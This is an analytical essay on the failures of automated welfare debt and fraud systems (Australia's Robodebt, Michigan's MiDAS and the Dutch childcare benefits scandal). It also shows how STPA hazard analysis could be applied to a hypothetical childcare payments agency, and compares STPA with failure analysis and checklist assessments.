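Australian employers report their workers' pay to the tax office, often as one total for the financial year. People on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's income. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the two records for years.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in 2023. According to the overview of its report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), officials had previously picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest and most suspicious discrepancies. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

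Officials then counted 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Checking them all at 20,000 a year would have taken more than four decades. The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. The commission doubted the premise, because a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment and the manual reviews had probably already recovered most of the money.

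Under the new process, the software sent the person the employer's figure and asked for an explanation online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the figure, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer gave. It recorded an overpayment for any benefit fortnight in which this average was high enough to reduce the payment. It could also add a 10% penalty automatically.

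Human Services ran pilots in 2015 and launched the full online system in September 2016, going from about 1,000 people in the last stage of a limited release to 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The press had already reported many debts that were demonstrably wrong. Yet about four-fifths of the scheme's roughly 1.15 million reviews came after the start of 2017, based on figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

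### Yearly figures for a fortnightly test

Suppose a person earns A$26,000 in ten fortnights of work, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the next sixteen fortnights on benefit. Suppose also, for simplicity, that people can earn A$150 a fortnight before their benefit falls (the free area) and then lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar (the taper). This person owes nothing because they had no income while on benefit.

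Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, or A$1,000 per fortnight. That is A$850 above the free area, and half of that excess, A$425, counts as an overpayment. Over sixteen fortnights, the false debt comes to A$6,800, even though the employer and the person had both reported the right amount. A 10% penalty would raise the debt to A$7,480.

The method can also miss real overpayments. Someone who is on benefit all year and conceals earnings of A$650 in each of six fortnights is overpaid A$1,500 under the same rules. Their earnings average A$150 a fortnight over the year, which equals the free area, so averaging shows no debt.

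Averaging works only for people whose income is steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who analysed government data for the royal commission, reported on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that such people were rare. Among people with earnings, income was stable across the financial year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

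Students were especially exposed to averaging errors, because the Australian tax year starts in July and the academic year starts around January. Deanna Amato, who brought the test case that led the government to concede, had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then claimed a student payment for the second half. Averaging assigned part of her wages to the months when she was studying.

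Officials could have discovered this from their own records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that they ran a trial calculation in November 2014. When they applied averaging to the 2010–11 files, 94% of the cases produced a debt. According to another internal document, averaging increased the debts by 13%. So high a rate of debts should have made officials suspicious enough to compare a sample of the results with real payslips.

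The same kind of tax data suited the Dutch childcare allowance, because the allowance depended on a year's income. Even in Australia, averaging had a narrow legitimate use. In 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, accepted that it could support a debt if other evidence showed steady fortnightly earnings over exactly the period the employer had reported. An agency could automate the calculation for that small group, but it would first need evidence that a person belonged to it.

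### Legal authority for each step

Robodebt's designers had legal warnings before the government approved the scheme. In November 2014 a policy adviser at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw benefit policy, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation". The adviser could not see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. In December a department lawyer gave similar advice in one cautious sentence.

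Human Services was slow to learn of the warning. Two Social Services officials later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear. They gave no sign of this to Human Services, which kept developing the idea. Its December draft included a checklist stating that the legal risk had been assessed and that the scheme needed no legislation. The commission found no evidence that anyone had asked the department's lawyers about it.

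In January 2015 Human Services did ask its lawyers whether it could apply a result automatically when someone failed to respond. The lawyers answered the questions they received, but Human Services had not asked whether averaging was lawful. An agency can easily mistake such advice for legal clearance. The request to the lawyers should therefore include a worked case with real numbers, such as the A$6,800 debt above, and ask whether that person would owe the money.

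A briefing in February told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, and the social services minister agreed that the departments should work on the changes. By early March, the proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change, and a cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the drafting, and that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the royal commission had referred to it.

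Later advice followed the same pattern. In 2017 a Social Services lawyer wrote that the government could rely on averaged income "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. In 2018 a private law firm advised that the government could not rely on it, but the department left that advice in draft and did not act on it. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived in September 2019, and in November the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt.

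Steps other than averaging also lacked legal authority. The letters told people they "need to tell us" about their income, but officials had not issued them under any of the legal powers to demand information. The penalty required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income, and the royal commission found no sign that anyone had considered this. A project team should therefore list every action the software will take and find the legal power for each.

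The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal say whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful. It also recommended that any legal advice on that point go to cabinet with the proposal, along with a statement of whether the government's own law office has reviewed and agreed with that advice. The government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process, which would have made the March 2015 omission much harder.

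Legal approval alone does not show that a decision should be automated. The Dutch Council of State upheld full recovery of childcare allowances for years. Australia's parliament could in theory have legalised averaging, and the person in the example would then have lawfully owed A$6,800.

### Overpayment is arithmetic, but fraud is not

Whether someone was overpaid can usually be calculated once the facts are known. Fraud also requires intent, so someone has to judge why the person gave a wrong answer. Michigan's unemployment agency gave both tasks to one computer system.

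The agency had reason to want better controls because the state auditor had found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). The agency hired private companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began flagging people for fraud in October 2013.

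MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, its "income-spreading" formula divided a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks of that quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income for some of those weeks. The Australian system made the same error over a longer period.

After a mismatch, the software sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account without explaining the suspicion, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Certain answers automatically led to a finding of fraud. Failing to return the form did too, according to the same court's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency then took money from people's wages, and some lost their homes.

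*Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of MiDAS fraud decisions were upheld on appeal, and treats this as a 92% error rate. But people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. *State review* (Michigan Public, 2016) reports that the first state review found errors in 93% of the cases it checked, though that review covered only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged.

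The best figures come from the state's full review, finished in August 2017 and reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85% of those. Investigators had played some part in the other 22,589, and reviewers reversed 44% of those. By the agency's own account, about 70% of all the findings were wrong.

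The comparison suggests that investigators helped, but the two groups contained different cases, so it isn't a fair test of people against software. The investigators also worked with the same faulty figures as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about half of the cases that involved staff, and attributes 72% of the reversals among those cases to wages averaged over a quarter.

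Across the whole review, most people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. In Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the law professor Michele Gilman says that most overpayments come from somebody's mistake on a complicated form. Partial automation would suit such cases. Software could calculate the overpayment from weekly wages, and an investigator would speak to the claimant before deciding whether there had been fraud. Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave that decision to trained staff.

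The same distinction applies to decisions about care. Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher wrote for the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), about a bill to change the country's disability insurance scheme. They accepted that software does complex calculations faster and more reliably than people. But the bill also permitted automated decisions that required discretion and "evaluative" judgement, such as how much support a person needs. Those questions have no single right answer that a programmer could encode. Software could still gather the records and work out the cost of a support plan once an official had chosen it.

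A government can also remove the need for judgement from a law so that software can apply it. The Dutch cabinet did this when it refused a hardship clause for childcare allowances. This made the rule easier to automate, but parents' circumstances still varied as much as before. If officials ask for exceptions to be deleted from a bill, they should treat that as a warning about the automation project.

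### Who has to prove what

People who apply for a benefit usually have to show that they qualify, and they normally have the documents to do so. When an agency demands money back years later, it should have to show that the debt exists. Reversing the burden of proof makes the person disprove the debt instead. Carney, a former member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals and an early critic of Robodebt, lists this reversal, averaging and the failure to apply the proper standard of proof among the scheme's legal faults.

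Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services asked people about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online.

Many people never saw the letters that gave them a chance to correct the figures before the software used them. The department wrote to old postal addresses and to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. An agency cannot wait forever for people who ignore its letters, but the unseen letters weaken the government's defence that everyone had a chance to correct the figures.

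Replying to the letter could be just as damaging. It asked people to confirm their employer and total earnings, and many did so because the total for the year was correct. Nobody warned them that the software would then average that total. Although they had told the truth both when they claimed and when they confirmed the total, they received a debt notice that did not explain the calculation.

In the older process, a discrepancy only started an inquiry. If the person could not explain it, an official could use legal powers to get detailed records from the employer. An agency can safely automate the process up to the point of sending a polite letter asking for an explanation. If nobody replies, a member of staff should check the address, read the file and ask the employer, and no debt should exist in the meantime. If these checks would cost more than a small debt is worth, the agency should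 not pursue it. The royal commission noted that nobody knew how many Robodebt recoveries had cost more than they brought in.

### The person nobody planned for

No design team can list every kind of claimant. A team may easily foresee a student whose year starts in the wrong month, but it will find it harder to think of someone whose employer appears under two names in two databases. Robodebt's software sometimes failed to match such names and counted the same earnings twice. It also deleted some income that people had already declared.

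The Robodebt Royal Commission found that the designers had not consulted outside welfare organisations or tested the screens on the people who would use them, many of whom had no reliable internet access or could not manage an online form. It recommended that the agency write down which groups a compliance programme might harm, decide how to treat them, and consult advocacy groups and frontline staff while designing the programme. It also recommended that staff speak to the person concerned before removing a note of vulnerability from their file, and that the software no longer let such notes expire automatically.

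Lists of vulnerable groups cover only the people somebody thought of. Everyone else depends on what the system does by default. When software doesn't recognise a claimant's situation, it can continue the payment and refer the case to an official, or it can force the case into the nearest category and act on it. Referral makes the claimant wait for an answer, while forcing the case into a category can leave them unable to pay the rent. An agency that chooses referral must also have enough staff to handle the cases, or delays will effectively deny people benefits.

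A pilot can show how large that queue will be. In Australia, the low response in 2015 was enough to predict that most people would end up with averaged debts, but Human Services launched the full system without properly evaluating the pilot. It later had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, which used up some of the savings that had justified removing officials. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million.

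### What automation does well

Decisions made by officials also harm people, though these harms attract fewer inquiries. People wait while clerks work through files, and two clerks may treat the same case differently. The Dutch student grant officials who gave girls less money because girls could sew were using the kind of discretion that critics of automation want to protect. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had stopped automatic fraud findings, judges still reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of cases, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. Many of the judges had new evidence, so the figure doesn't measure staff error alone, but it gives little reason to think that staff judgement was reliable.

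The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry into AI, lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency as the main benefits. It also records a disagreement about bias. The computer scientist Anton van den Hengel told the inquiry that machine bias is easier to detect than human bias because people can test a machine directly. A research centre on automated decisions replied that correcting the outputs had not yet proved effective, and that even the largest technology companies struggled with it. Both could be right, since a bias that is easy to detect may still be hard to remove.

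Decisions made by rule-based software are easier to check and correct than those made by officials. An auditor can run the same case twice, changing only the claimant's sex, and compare the results. The software also leaves records that allow mass correction. Once Australia accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could identify the affected debts and cancel or refund them all, including those of people who had never complained. Nobody could have done the same for the students whom those Dutch officials had short-changed.

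Applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule and the data are right. In a week, a careless official might have averaged a few people's incomes, whereas Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices.

The most promising use of automation is to pay people what they are owed, as Dutch child benefit already does nationally. Parents don't need to know the rules or remember a deadline, which should help families who would otherwise miss out. Computers make a large share of the decisions, but that share doesn't show how many such families there are. The scheme suits automation because a child's age is recorded in a public register and means the same thing there as in the benefit law.

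An agency can also use data matching to look for people it has underpaid. The five questions still apply, but a mistake does less immediate harm when the result is a payment or an invitation to claim. This is a good reason to let software grant benefits on weaker evidence than withdrawing them would require. That works only if the agency bears the cost of its own mistakes instead of demanding the money back years later, as the Dutch benefits office did with childcare allowances.

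## Analysing hazards before the system is built

A decision suited to automation can still go wrong because of how the agency builds the system around it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Nancy Leveson's method for finding such problems at the design stage. Analysts start from the outcomes they want to prevent and work backwards to the commands, delays and misunderstandings that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps and advises starting before the detailed design exists, because changes cost more later.

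A hypothetical Childcare Payments Agency pays an allowance, typically €500, to each of 100,000 households on the first of each month. The agency plans to use a risk-scoring model to choose claims for checking. Every month the model will rank all the claims, and software will write to the parents whose claims rank highest, asking for contracts and invoices. If no documents arrive within 21 days, the software will stop the payments. Caseworkers will examine whatever parents send, decide whether each household qualifies, and pass any overpayment to a separate debt collection unit.

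### Losses, hazards and constraints

The agency first asks the people with a stake in the allowance which outcomes they could not accept. Suppose that parents, caseworkers, childcare centres and the ministry agree on four losses:

- L-1: An entitled household cannot pay for rent, food or childcare.
- L-2: The agency treats an honest parent as a fraudster.
- L-3: A household ends up with a debt it cannot repay.
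- L-4: Public money goes to people who have no right to it.

L-4 belongs on the list even if the team is mainly worried about wrongful accusations, because without it a system that never checked a claim would count as the safest.

The next step is to list the hazards. Leveson and Thomas say each hazard should name the system, the condition to prevent and the losses it could lead to, but not a component or a cause. "The model is biased" breaks this rule, and a team that started with it might overlook families whose payments stop for reasons unrelated to the model. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it doesn't specify the danger, and recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten. The invented agency can start with three.

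| Hazard | Losses | Constraint | If the hazard occurs anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: The agency withholds money from an entitled household | L-1, L-3 | The agency must pay entitled households in full and on time | It must find the error and pay the arrears before the next rent is due |
| H-2: The agency keeps paying a household more than it is due | L-3, L-4 | The agency must pay no more than the amount due | It must find the overpayment within three months and recover it at a rate the household can afford |
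| H-3: The agency's files present an unproven suspicion as a fact | L-1, L-2 | The agency must keep suspicions separate from findings | It must correct the file and inform everyone who received it |

Each constraint is a requirement that rules out a hazard. It specifies what must be true but not how to achieve it, because a team that writes "add a second reviewer" at this stage may miss a better solution.

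The three-month limit is harder to set. Where Leveson and Thomas do not yet have a number, they write "TBD" (to be determined) and carry on with the analysis. In their main example, an aircraft braking system, engineers can calculate how soon after landing the brakes must engage. The acceptable number of months of overpayment cannot be calculated, because it depends on how much waste the public will tolerate and how much debt a poor family can bear. A minister should therefore set the limit and defend it.

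### Drawing the control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure, with control actions as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up. The process under control goes at the bottom. In a thesis on the Wajong disability benefit, *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems*, Pel (2022) put the citizen's income there. The same choice suits the childcare agency, since its job is to keep a household's income safe rather than control the household.

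| Controller | What it does to the level below | What it needs to hear back |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Passes the law and the budget | Hardship and wrongly stopped payments, as well as fraud and savings |
| Ministry | Sets targets and detailed rules | Appeal results, complaints and error counts |
| Agency managers | Set procedures, staffing and the number of checks | How many checks find nothing wrong, and how long payments stay stopped |
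| Caseworkers | Approve, reduce, stop or restart payments | Parents' documents, whether letters arrived, and why the model picked the claim |
| Model and payment software | Choose claims, send letters, and pay or withhold money | Income and childcare records, parents' replies and caseworkers' decisions |

Several other parties belong at the sides of the drawing. The tax authority and the childcare centres supply data, the debt collection unit acts on the agency's findings, and the courts can overturn those findings. The people who train the model are controllers too, because their choice of examples determines what the model learns to detect. Engineers can easily leave them out if they draw only the running system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore extends the control loops to cover the whole development of a machine-learning model, starting with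 its data.

For each controller, the team writes down its responsibility, the information it needs to carry that out, and where the information comes from. In the invented agency, the software is responsible for stopping payments to households that no longer qualify. It needs information about whether a household qualifies, but it receives only a record of whether documents have arrived. It also has no information about whether the letter reached the parent.

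The drawing also shows a gap at the debt collection unit, which will receive a list of names, amounts and codes but has no channel for asking a caseworker what a code means. Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing the structure can make such flaws "painfully obvious". They also warn that an arrow shows only that a channel exists. Caseworkers may ignore a procedure, and a ministry may leave its error reports unread.

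### Seven ways to stop a payment wrongly

In the third step, the team looks for circumstances in which each control action would create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action. A controller can fail to act when action is needed, or act when it should not. It can act too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the action lasts for some time, as a stopped payment does, the controller can also continue it too long or end it too soon. Leveson and Thomas say these four types cover every possibility. The second type includes actions that are wrong only in their size or direction.

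An entry must state the actual circumstances, not the controller's information about them. The team should write "The software stops payment to an entitled household" rather than "The software stops payment because the parent is recorded as having ignored the letter". The second version already includes one explanation, and the team should leave explanations to the final step because there may be others.

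| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not stop payment after a parent reports that the child has left childcare | H-2 | The parent's report ends the payment from the date given, without waiting for a caseworker |
| Given | The software stops payment to an entitled household that has not answered a letter | H-1 | Silence alone never stops a payment; a caseworker must first have evidence that the entitlement has ended |
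| Given, but too large | A caseworker stops the whole payment when only part of the claim is in doubt | H-1 | Caseworkers can withhold only the disputed amount |
| Too early | A caseworker stops payment before the parent's time to reply has run out | H-1 | The software blocks a stop until the parent has replied or the deadline has passed |
| Too late | A caseworker stops payment months after the records showed that the household no longer qualified | H-2 | The software sends any change that affects entitlement to a caseworker within a week |
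| Kept up too long | The software keeps a payment stopped after the parent has proved entitlement | H-1 | Payment restarts ten working days after the documents arrive, unless a caseworker has decided otherwise and given reasons |
| Ended too soon | The software restarts payment at the old rate when the household's income has risen | H-2 | The software recalculates the amount before restarting |

Leveson and Thomas would keep a wrongly stopped benefit in the table even though parents can appeal, which might prevent lasting harm. A safeguard can fail, as the Dutch objection procedure did, and nobody would deliberately design a system to make the error.

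The row about withholding too much describes the Dutch all-or-nothing rule. A team that had done this exercise in 2009 would have had to write down that a parent who was €100 short could lose €9,000. The team might have kept the rule, but it would have recorded the choice in a document that others could question.

Each requirement can also create a new hazard. If payments restart automatically after ten working days, some money will go to people who sent in false documents. The team should therefore treat "restart payment" as another control action and go through the four types again.

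### Writing loss scenarios

The last step explains how an unsafe control action, such as stopping an entitled household's payment, could happen. Suppose a family moves in March. The municipality updates its register within days, but the agency copies the register only once a quarter. The agency's letter goes to the old flat on 5 April, the software records 21 days without a reply, and the family's €500 does not arrive on 1 May, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The agency could prevent this by checking the address before it starts counting the days.

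Another parent replies the next day, but the documents wait four weeks in a scanning queue. The software counts a reply only when the scan reaches the case file, so it stops the payment. An address check would not help this parent. The agency would need to count the reply as received on the day the documents arrive, or pause the deadline whenever the queue grows too long.

In a separated couple, the father pays the childcare centre and the mother claims the allowance. The caseworker must, under the instructions, reject any invoice in someone else's name, and so rejects the father's invoice and stops the mother's allowance. The fault is in the rule, since the caseworker has all the facts and has followed the procedure.

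In other scenarios, everyone makes the right decision but it does not have the intended effect. A caseworker discovers the mistake and orders the payment to restart on 27 April, two days after the May payment file closed. The screen shows the claim as active, so the caseworker has no reason to send the money another way, and the family waits until June.

This step requires the most imagination, and beginners often get stuck. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, both to help them and to help reviewers find gaps. A caseworker who has watched the scanning queue grow may be more useful at this step than an engineer who knows the formal procedure.

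### Three mechanisms in the Dutch scandal

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) applies STPA to the Dutch Tax Administration as it was during the childcare benefits scandal. It examines "digital cages", Peeters and Widlak's term for what happens when people are excluded by linked government databases that nobody they can reach is able to correct. It identifies three mechanisms, all familiar to safety engineers from other fields.

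The first mechanism was uncoordinated control of a shared database. The Tax Administration recorded suspicions of fraud in the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), and several divisions could add and change these signals under their own procedures. A caseworker could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it. The divisions' procedures diverged, and the quality of the data fell.

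Enbergs (2024), in *Controlling the Point of Emergence*, the master's thesis behind the paper, explains why nobody corrected this. The system's users included the benefits office, the fiscal investigators and the divisions for private taxpayers, small businesses and large companies. The small-business division owned the system, but the developers worked in a unit of the large-companies division. No neutral party was responsible for reconciling the users' needs. The benefits office's fraud desk also sent signals to other government bodies before its own teams had verified them.

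The invented agency would have the same problem if it shared a file of suspicions with the tax authority. The agency could require every entry to include its author, the evidence and an expiry date, and put one person in charge of the file's rules.

Enbergs and colleagues found a runaway feedback loop in the second mechanism. The Tax Administration kept a *toezichtslijst*, a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once a person was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. The extra scrutiny gave officials more opportunities to find fraud, or to believe they had found it. Until 2019 the Tax Administration also used data from the list to train and test the models.

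People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average, according to PwC's investigation of the database's effects, *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), which Enbergs and colleagues cite. This shows that names were hard to remove once listed, but it does not measure how much the loop amplified suspicion, because people would also have stayed on the list for years if the office had forgotten to review it. Enbergs and colleagues do not report how many fraud findings the extra scrutiny produced.

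The danger of such a loop is that it can perpetuate an initial imbalance in checks. Suppose the Childcare Payments Agency serves two towns with 10,000 claimants each, and 5% of claims in each town contain an error. After a tip, it checks 600 claims in the northern town and 400 in the southern one, and finds 30 errors and 20 errors. The north now accounts for 60% of known errors, and a model trained on these totals will reproduce that share. If the agency divides each year's 1,000 checks in that proportion, it will keep checking 600 claims in the north and 400 in the south, although the towns are identical.

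The result is worse if the agency sends every check to the town with the higher total. All 1,000 checks then go north and find 50 errors, while the south appears to have none, so the next model will predict an even larger difference between the towns. The agency can avoid this by comparing error rates, which are 5% of checks in both towns, and by continuing to check some claims at random so that it keeps getting data from the south.

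A monitoring list could do more damage than these totals, which at least count real errors. If the Dutch models used names on the list as examples of wrongdoing, they could have learned from unconfirmed suspicions. Testing them on the same list would have hidden the problem, because a model that reproduced the officials' suspicions would have looked accurate.

The third mechanism was a misread checkbox called "1x1". According to Enbergs, caseworkers used it to mark people whose further requests had to be assessed one by one. The debt collection centre had no direct access to the fraud database and worked from lists that included the mark. Its staff had been misinformed and believed that the mark meant proven fraud, so they refused these people a personal payment plan.

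Two groups of officials attached different meanings to the same mark, which safety engineers would call a mismatch of mental models. The software passed on the mark exactly as the caseworkers had entered it, so testing the software would probably have found nothing wrong. Asking three people at the debt collection centre what "1x1" meant would have quickly exposed the problem. The debt collection unit in the invented agency has the same weakness, and its designers could replace the codes with plain sentences, such as "needs checking; no finding of fraud".

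### Analysing a whole social security system

Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, attempted a broader analysis of systems still in use. They studied the UWV, which runs unemployment and disability benefits, and the Social Insurance Bank. They worked while the Netherlands was setting up a watchdog for algorithms within its data protection authority. Before starting STPA, they carried out an actor analysis, which maps the organisations involved, their interests and their power.

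They settled on six losses:

1. A citizen uses benefits without being entitled to them, deliberately or by accident.
2. A citizen does not use benefits they are entitled to.
3. The agency assesses a benefit incorrectly.
4. A citizen faces unjust or disproportionate investigations and measures.
5. A citizen does not get efficient help.
6. A citizen cannot exercise their rights.

An analysis prompted by a fraud scandal can easily overlook the second loss, because people who never claim do not appear in the agency's case files.

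Segeren and colleagues then named three hazards. First, algorithmic systems may use flawed logic, for instance in the criteria for choosing whom to investigate. Second, they may use flawed information. This is a particular danger in the Netherlands because a network called SUWInet links the databases of many agencies. Two agencies may define the same term differently, and a change in one database can automatically affect a decision elsewhere. Third, citizens may misunderstand how algorithms affect their benefits, and so not know what to contest.

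They did not specify constraints, partly because they had chosen to concentrate on losses and hazards. They also found specific constraints difficult to state, which they attributed to the type of system and the breadth of the analysis.

The wording of the hazards may have added to the difficulty. Under the handbook's rules, flawed logic is a cause, so it belongs in the last step. Restated as a constraint, it becomes "algorithms must not use flawed logic", which no tester could check. The invented agency's H-1 is easier to turn into a test, because someone can count the entitled households whose money arrived late.

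Enbergs states six main constraints, with many subdivisions. No agency can guarantee the first, "System must ensure citizens are not misclassified", with imperfect data, and Enbergs describes the constraints as aspirations. A constraint that limited how long a misclassified person may go without money would be more useful to an agency.

### Failure analysis and checklists

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method. Engineers list the functions of each component or the steps of a process, and ask how each could fail and what would follow. Usually they also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. If a failure to print the agency's letters scored 8, 2 and 3, the product would be 48, and the team would deal with it before a failure with a product of 20.

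FMEA should work well for the agency's printers, servers and data transfers, and its ranking is useful to a manager with a small budget. It works less well for hazards that arise without any component failing. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars could not drive off the ferries in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. The device worked as intended, so a list of its possible failures would not have included this problem, although an imaginative team might have thought of it anyway.

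*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), by Rismani and co-authors, compares FMEA and STPA as ways of dealing with harm from machine learning. FMEA focuses on how functions or steps fail. STPA does not consider likelihood and models the control and feedback between the parts of a system, including people. An agency can use FMEA for the components and STPA for the whole system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, adapts STPA for machine-learning systems, because Leveson developed it to prevent deaths and physical damage and many of the harms these systems cause are of other kinds.

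Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison that had been made, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. They also report that in some cases the analysts had not been told about an accident, and only STPA found its cause. The accident results are impressive because they test foresight. But Leveson invented STPA, and she and Thomas teach it, so these claims need support from people with less at stake.

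Others describe STPA as more demanding. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to help. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that becoming proficient takes training and practice with a qualified instructor. Both views may be right, since STPA could take less work than a full failure analysis of an aircraft and still take far more than filling in a form.

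Many public bodies use checklist impact assessments, which apply the same questions to every system, such as what data it uses, whom it might disadvantage and whether a person reviews its results. The law requires some of these assessments. A checklist is quick to complete, and it can remind a team of a legal duty that they might not identify through STPA.

The weakness of a checklist is that a truthful answer can be misleading. The Dutch benefits office could have truthfully answered yes to a checklist question about whether an official reviewed the highest-scoring claims. An analyst working through the control structure would have asked what the reviewer could see, and learned that the software did not show the reasons for the score. Checklist authors can add that question, but they usually learn that it is needed only after a disaster elsewhere.

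### How far can the method be trusted in welfare?

Losses are harder to agree on in welfare than in aviation, where everyone counts a crash as a loss. Segeren and colleagues found that welfare agencies work under conflicting goals. The agencies must treat each case with care but process cases efficiently, serve citizens but catch those who cheat, and fit help to the individual but treat everyone equally. Political priorities also shift. Dutch politics stressed efficiency and fighting fraud in the early 2010s and careful service by the early 2020s, and the emphasis on efficiency has recently returned.

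STPA cannot settle these conflicts and could make a bad policy more effective. Officials who believed that 80% of the parents in a group were in the wrong might have left wrongful accusation off their list of losses. STPA would then have helped them build a system that stopped payments very reliably. *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain* (Segeren, 2024) notes that STPA risks a negative bias and deals with competing values less subtly than an actor analysis.

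An agency can reduce the danger by publishing its list of losses and giving claimants a say in it before design begins. Segeren and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2024 study of public-sector machine learning by Delfos and co-authors, suggest that involving citizens helps an agency notice hazards that narrow performance targets leave out. The experts interviewed for Segeren's thesis included someone from the national council representing benefit clients, but nobody was interviewed as a claimant.

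Analysts also have to decide where the system ends, which can determine what they find. Enbergs treated government policy as part of the environment, reasoning that system designers cannot change it. That put the demand for full repayment, a main cause of the parents' ruin, outside the system. Segeren and colleagues included lawmaking, but their diagrams became too complicated to print in the article.

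Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers can at least partly control. For a benefit agency, that should include any rule it has chosen for itself or could ask a minister to change. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule therefore belonged inside the boundary.

Even if an agency sets a wide boundary for its analysis, it cannot solve some problems alone. Pel concluded that "ripple effects" from one agency to another, like those in the Wajong case, arise mainly because no controller oversees the separate agencies and laws. Suppose the Childcare Payments Agency corrects a mistake by paying a family six months' arrears, €3,000, at once, and another agency's software counts the money as new income and cuts the family's rent support. The childcare agency can include this hazard in its analysis, but it cannot change the other agency's software.

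The Dutch findings also benefit from hindsight, because Enbergs and colleagues knew how the scandal had ended. Their evidence for the monitoring list and the checkbox comes largely from PwC's report, so the investigators had found the facts without STPA. STPA added an explanation of how the facts fitted together, in terms that apply to other agencies.

A team following the handbook in 2013 would have looked for conflicting controllers and for information that recipients might misinterpret. It would also have looked for many other things, and nobody can say whether it would have noticed the ones that mattered. Enbergs preferred STPA to CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents, because the aim was to derive design rules for future systems. The thesis therefore did not test whether STPA could have predicted the scandal.

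There is very little evidence that STPA prevents harm in welfare. Enbergs discussed the thesis's proposed remedies with workshop participants and called for empirical studies of whether they work. Pel designed a simulation to explore how ripple effects arise, but it was not yet suitable for this. Even for machine-learning systems in general, Qi and colleagues considered it unclear how effective the adapted versions of STPA were and how widely they applied.

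To test STPA fairly, two teams could analyse the same planned benefit system, one with STPA and the other with the agency's usual checklist, and seal their results. A year after launch, a reviewer could compare both analyses with the complaints, the appeals and a random sample of cases to see which team had foreseen more of the harm and how many of each team's warnings had been false alarms.

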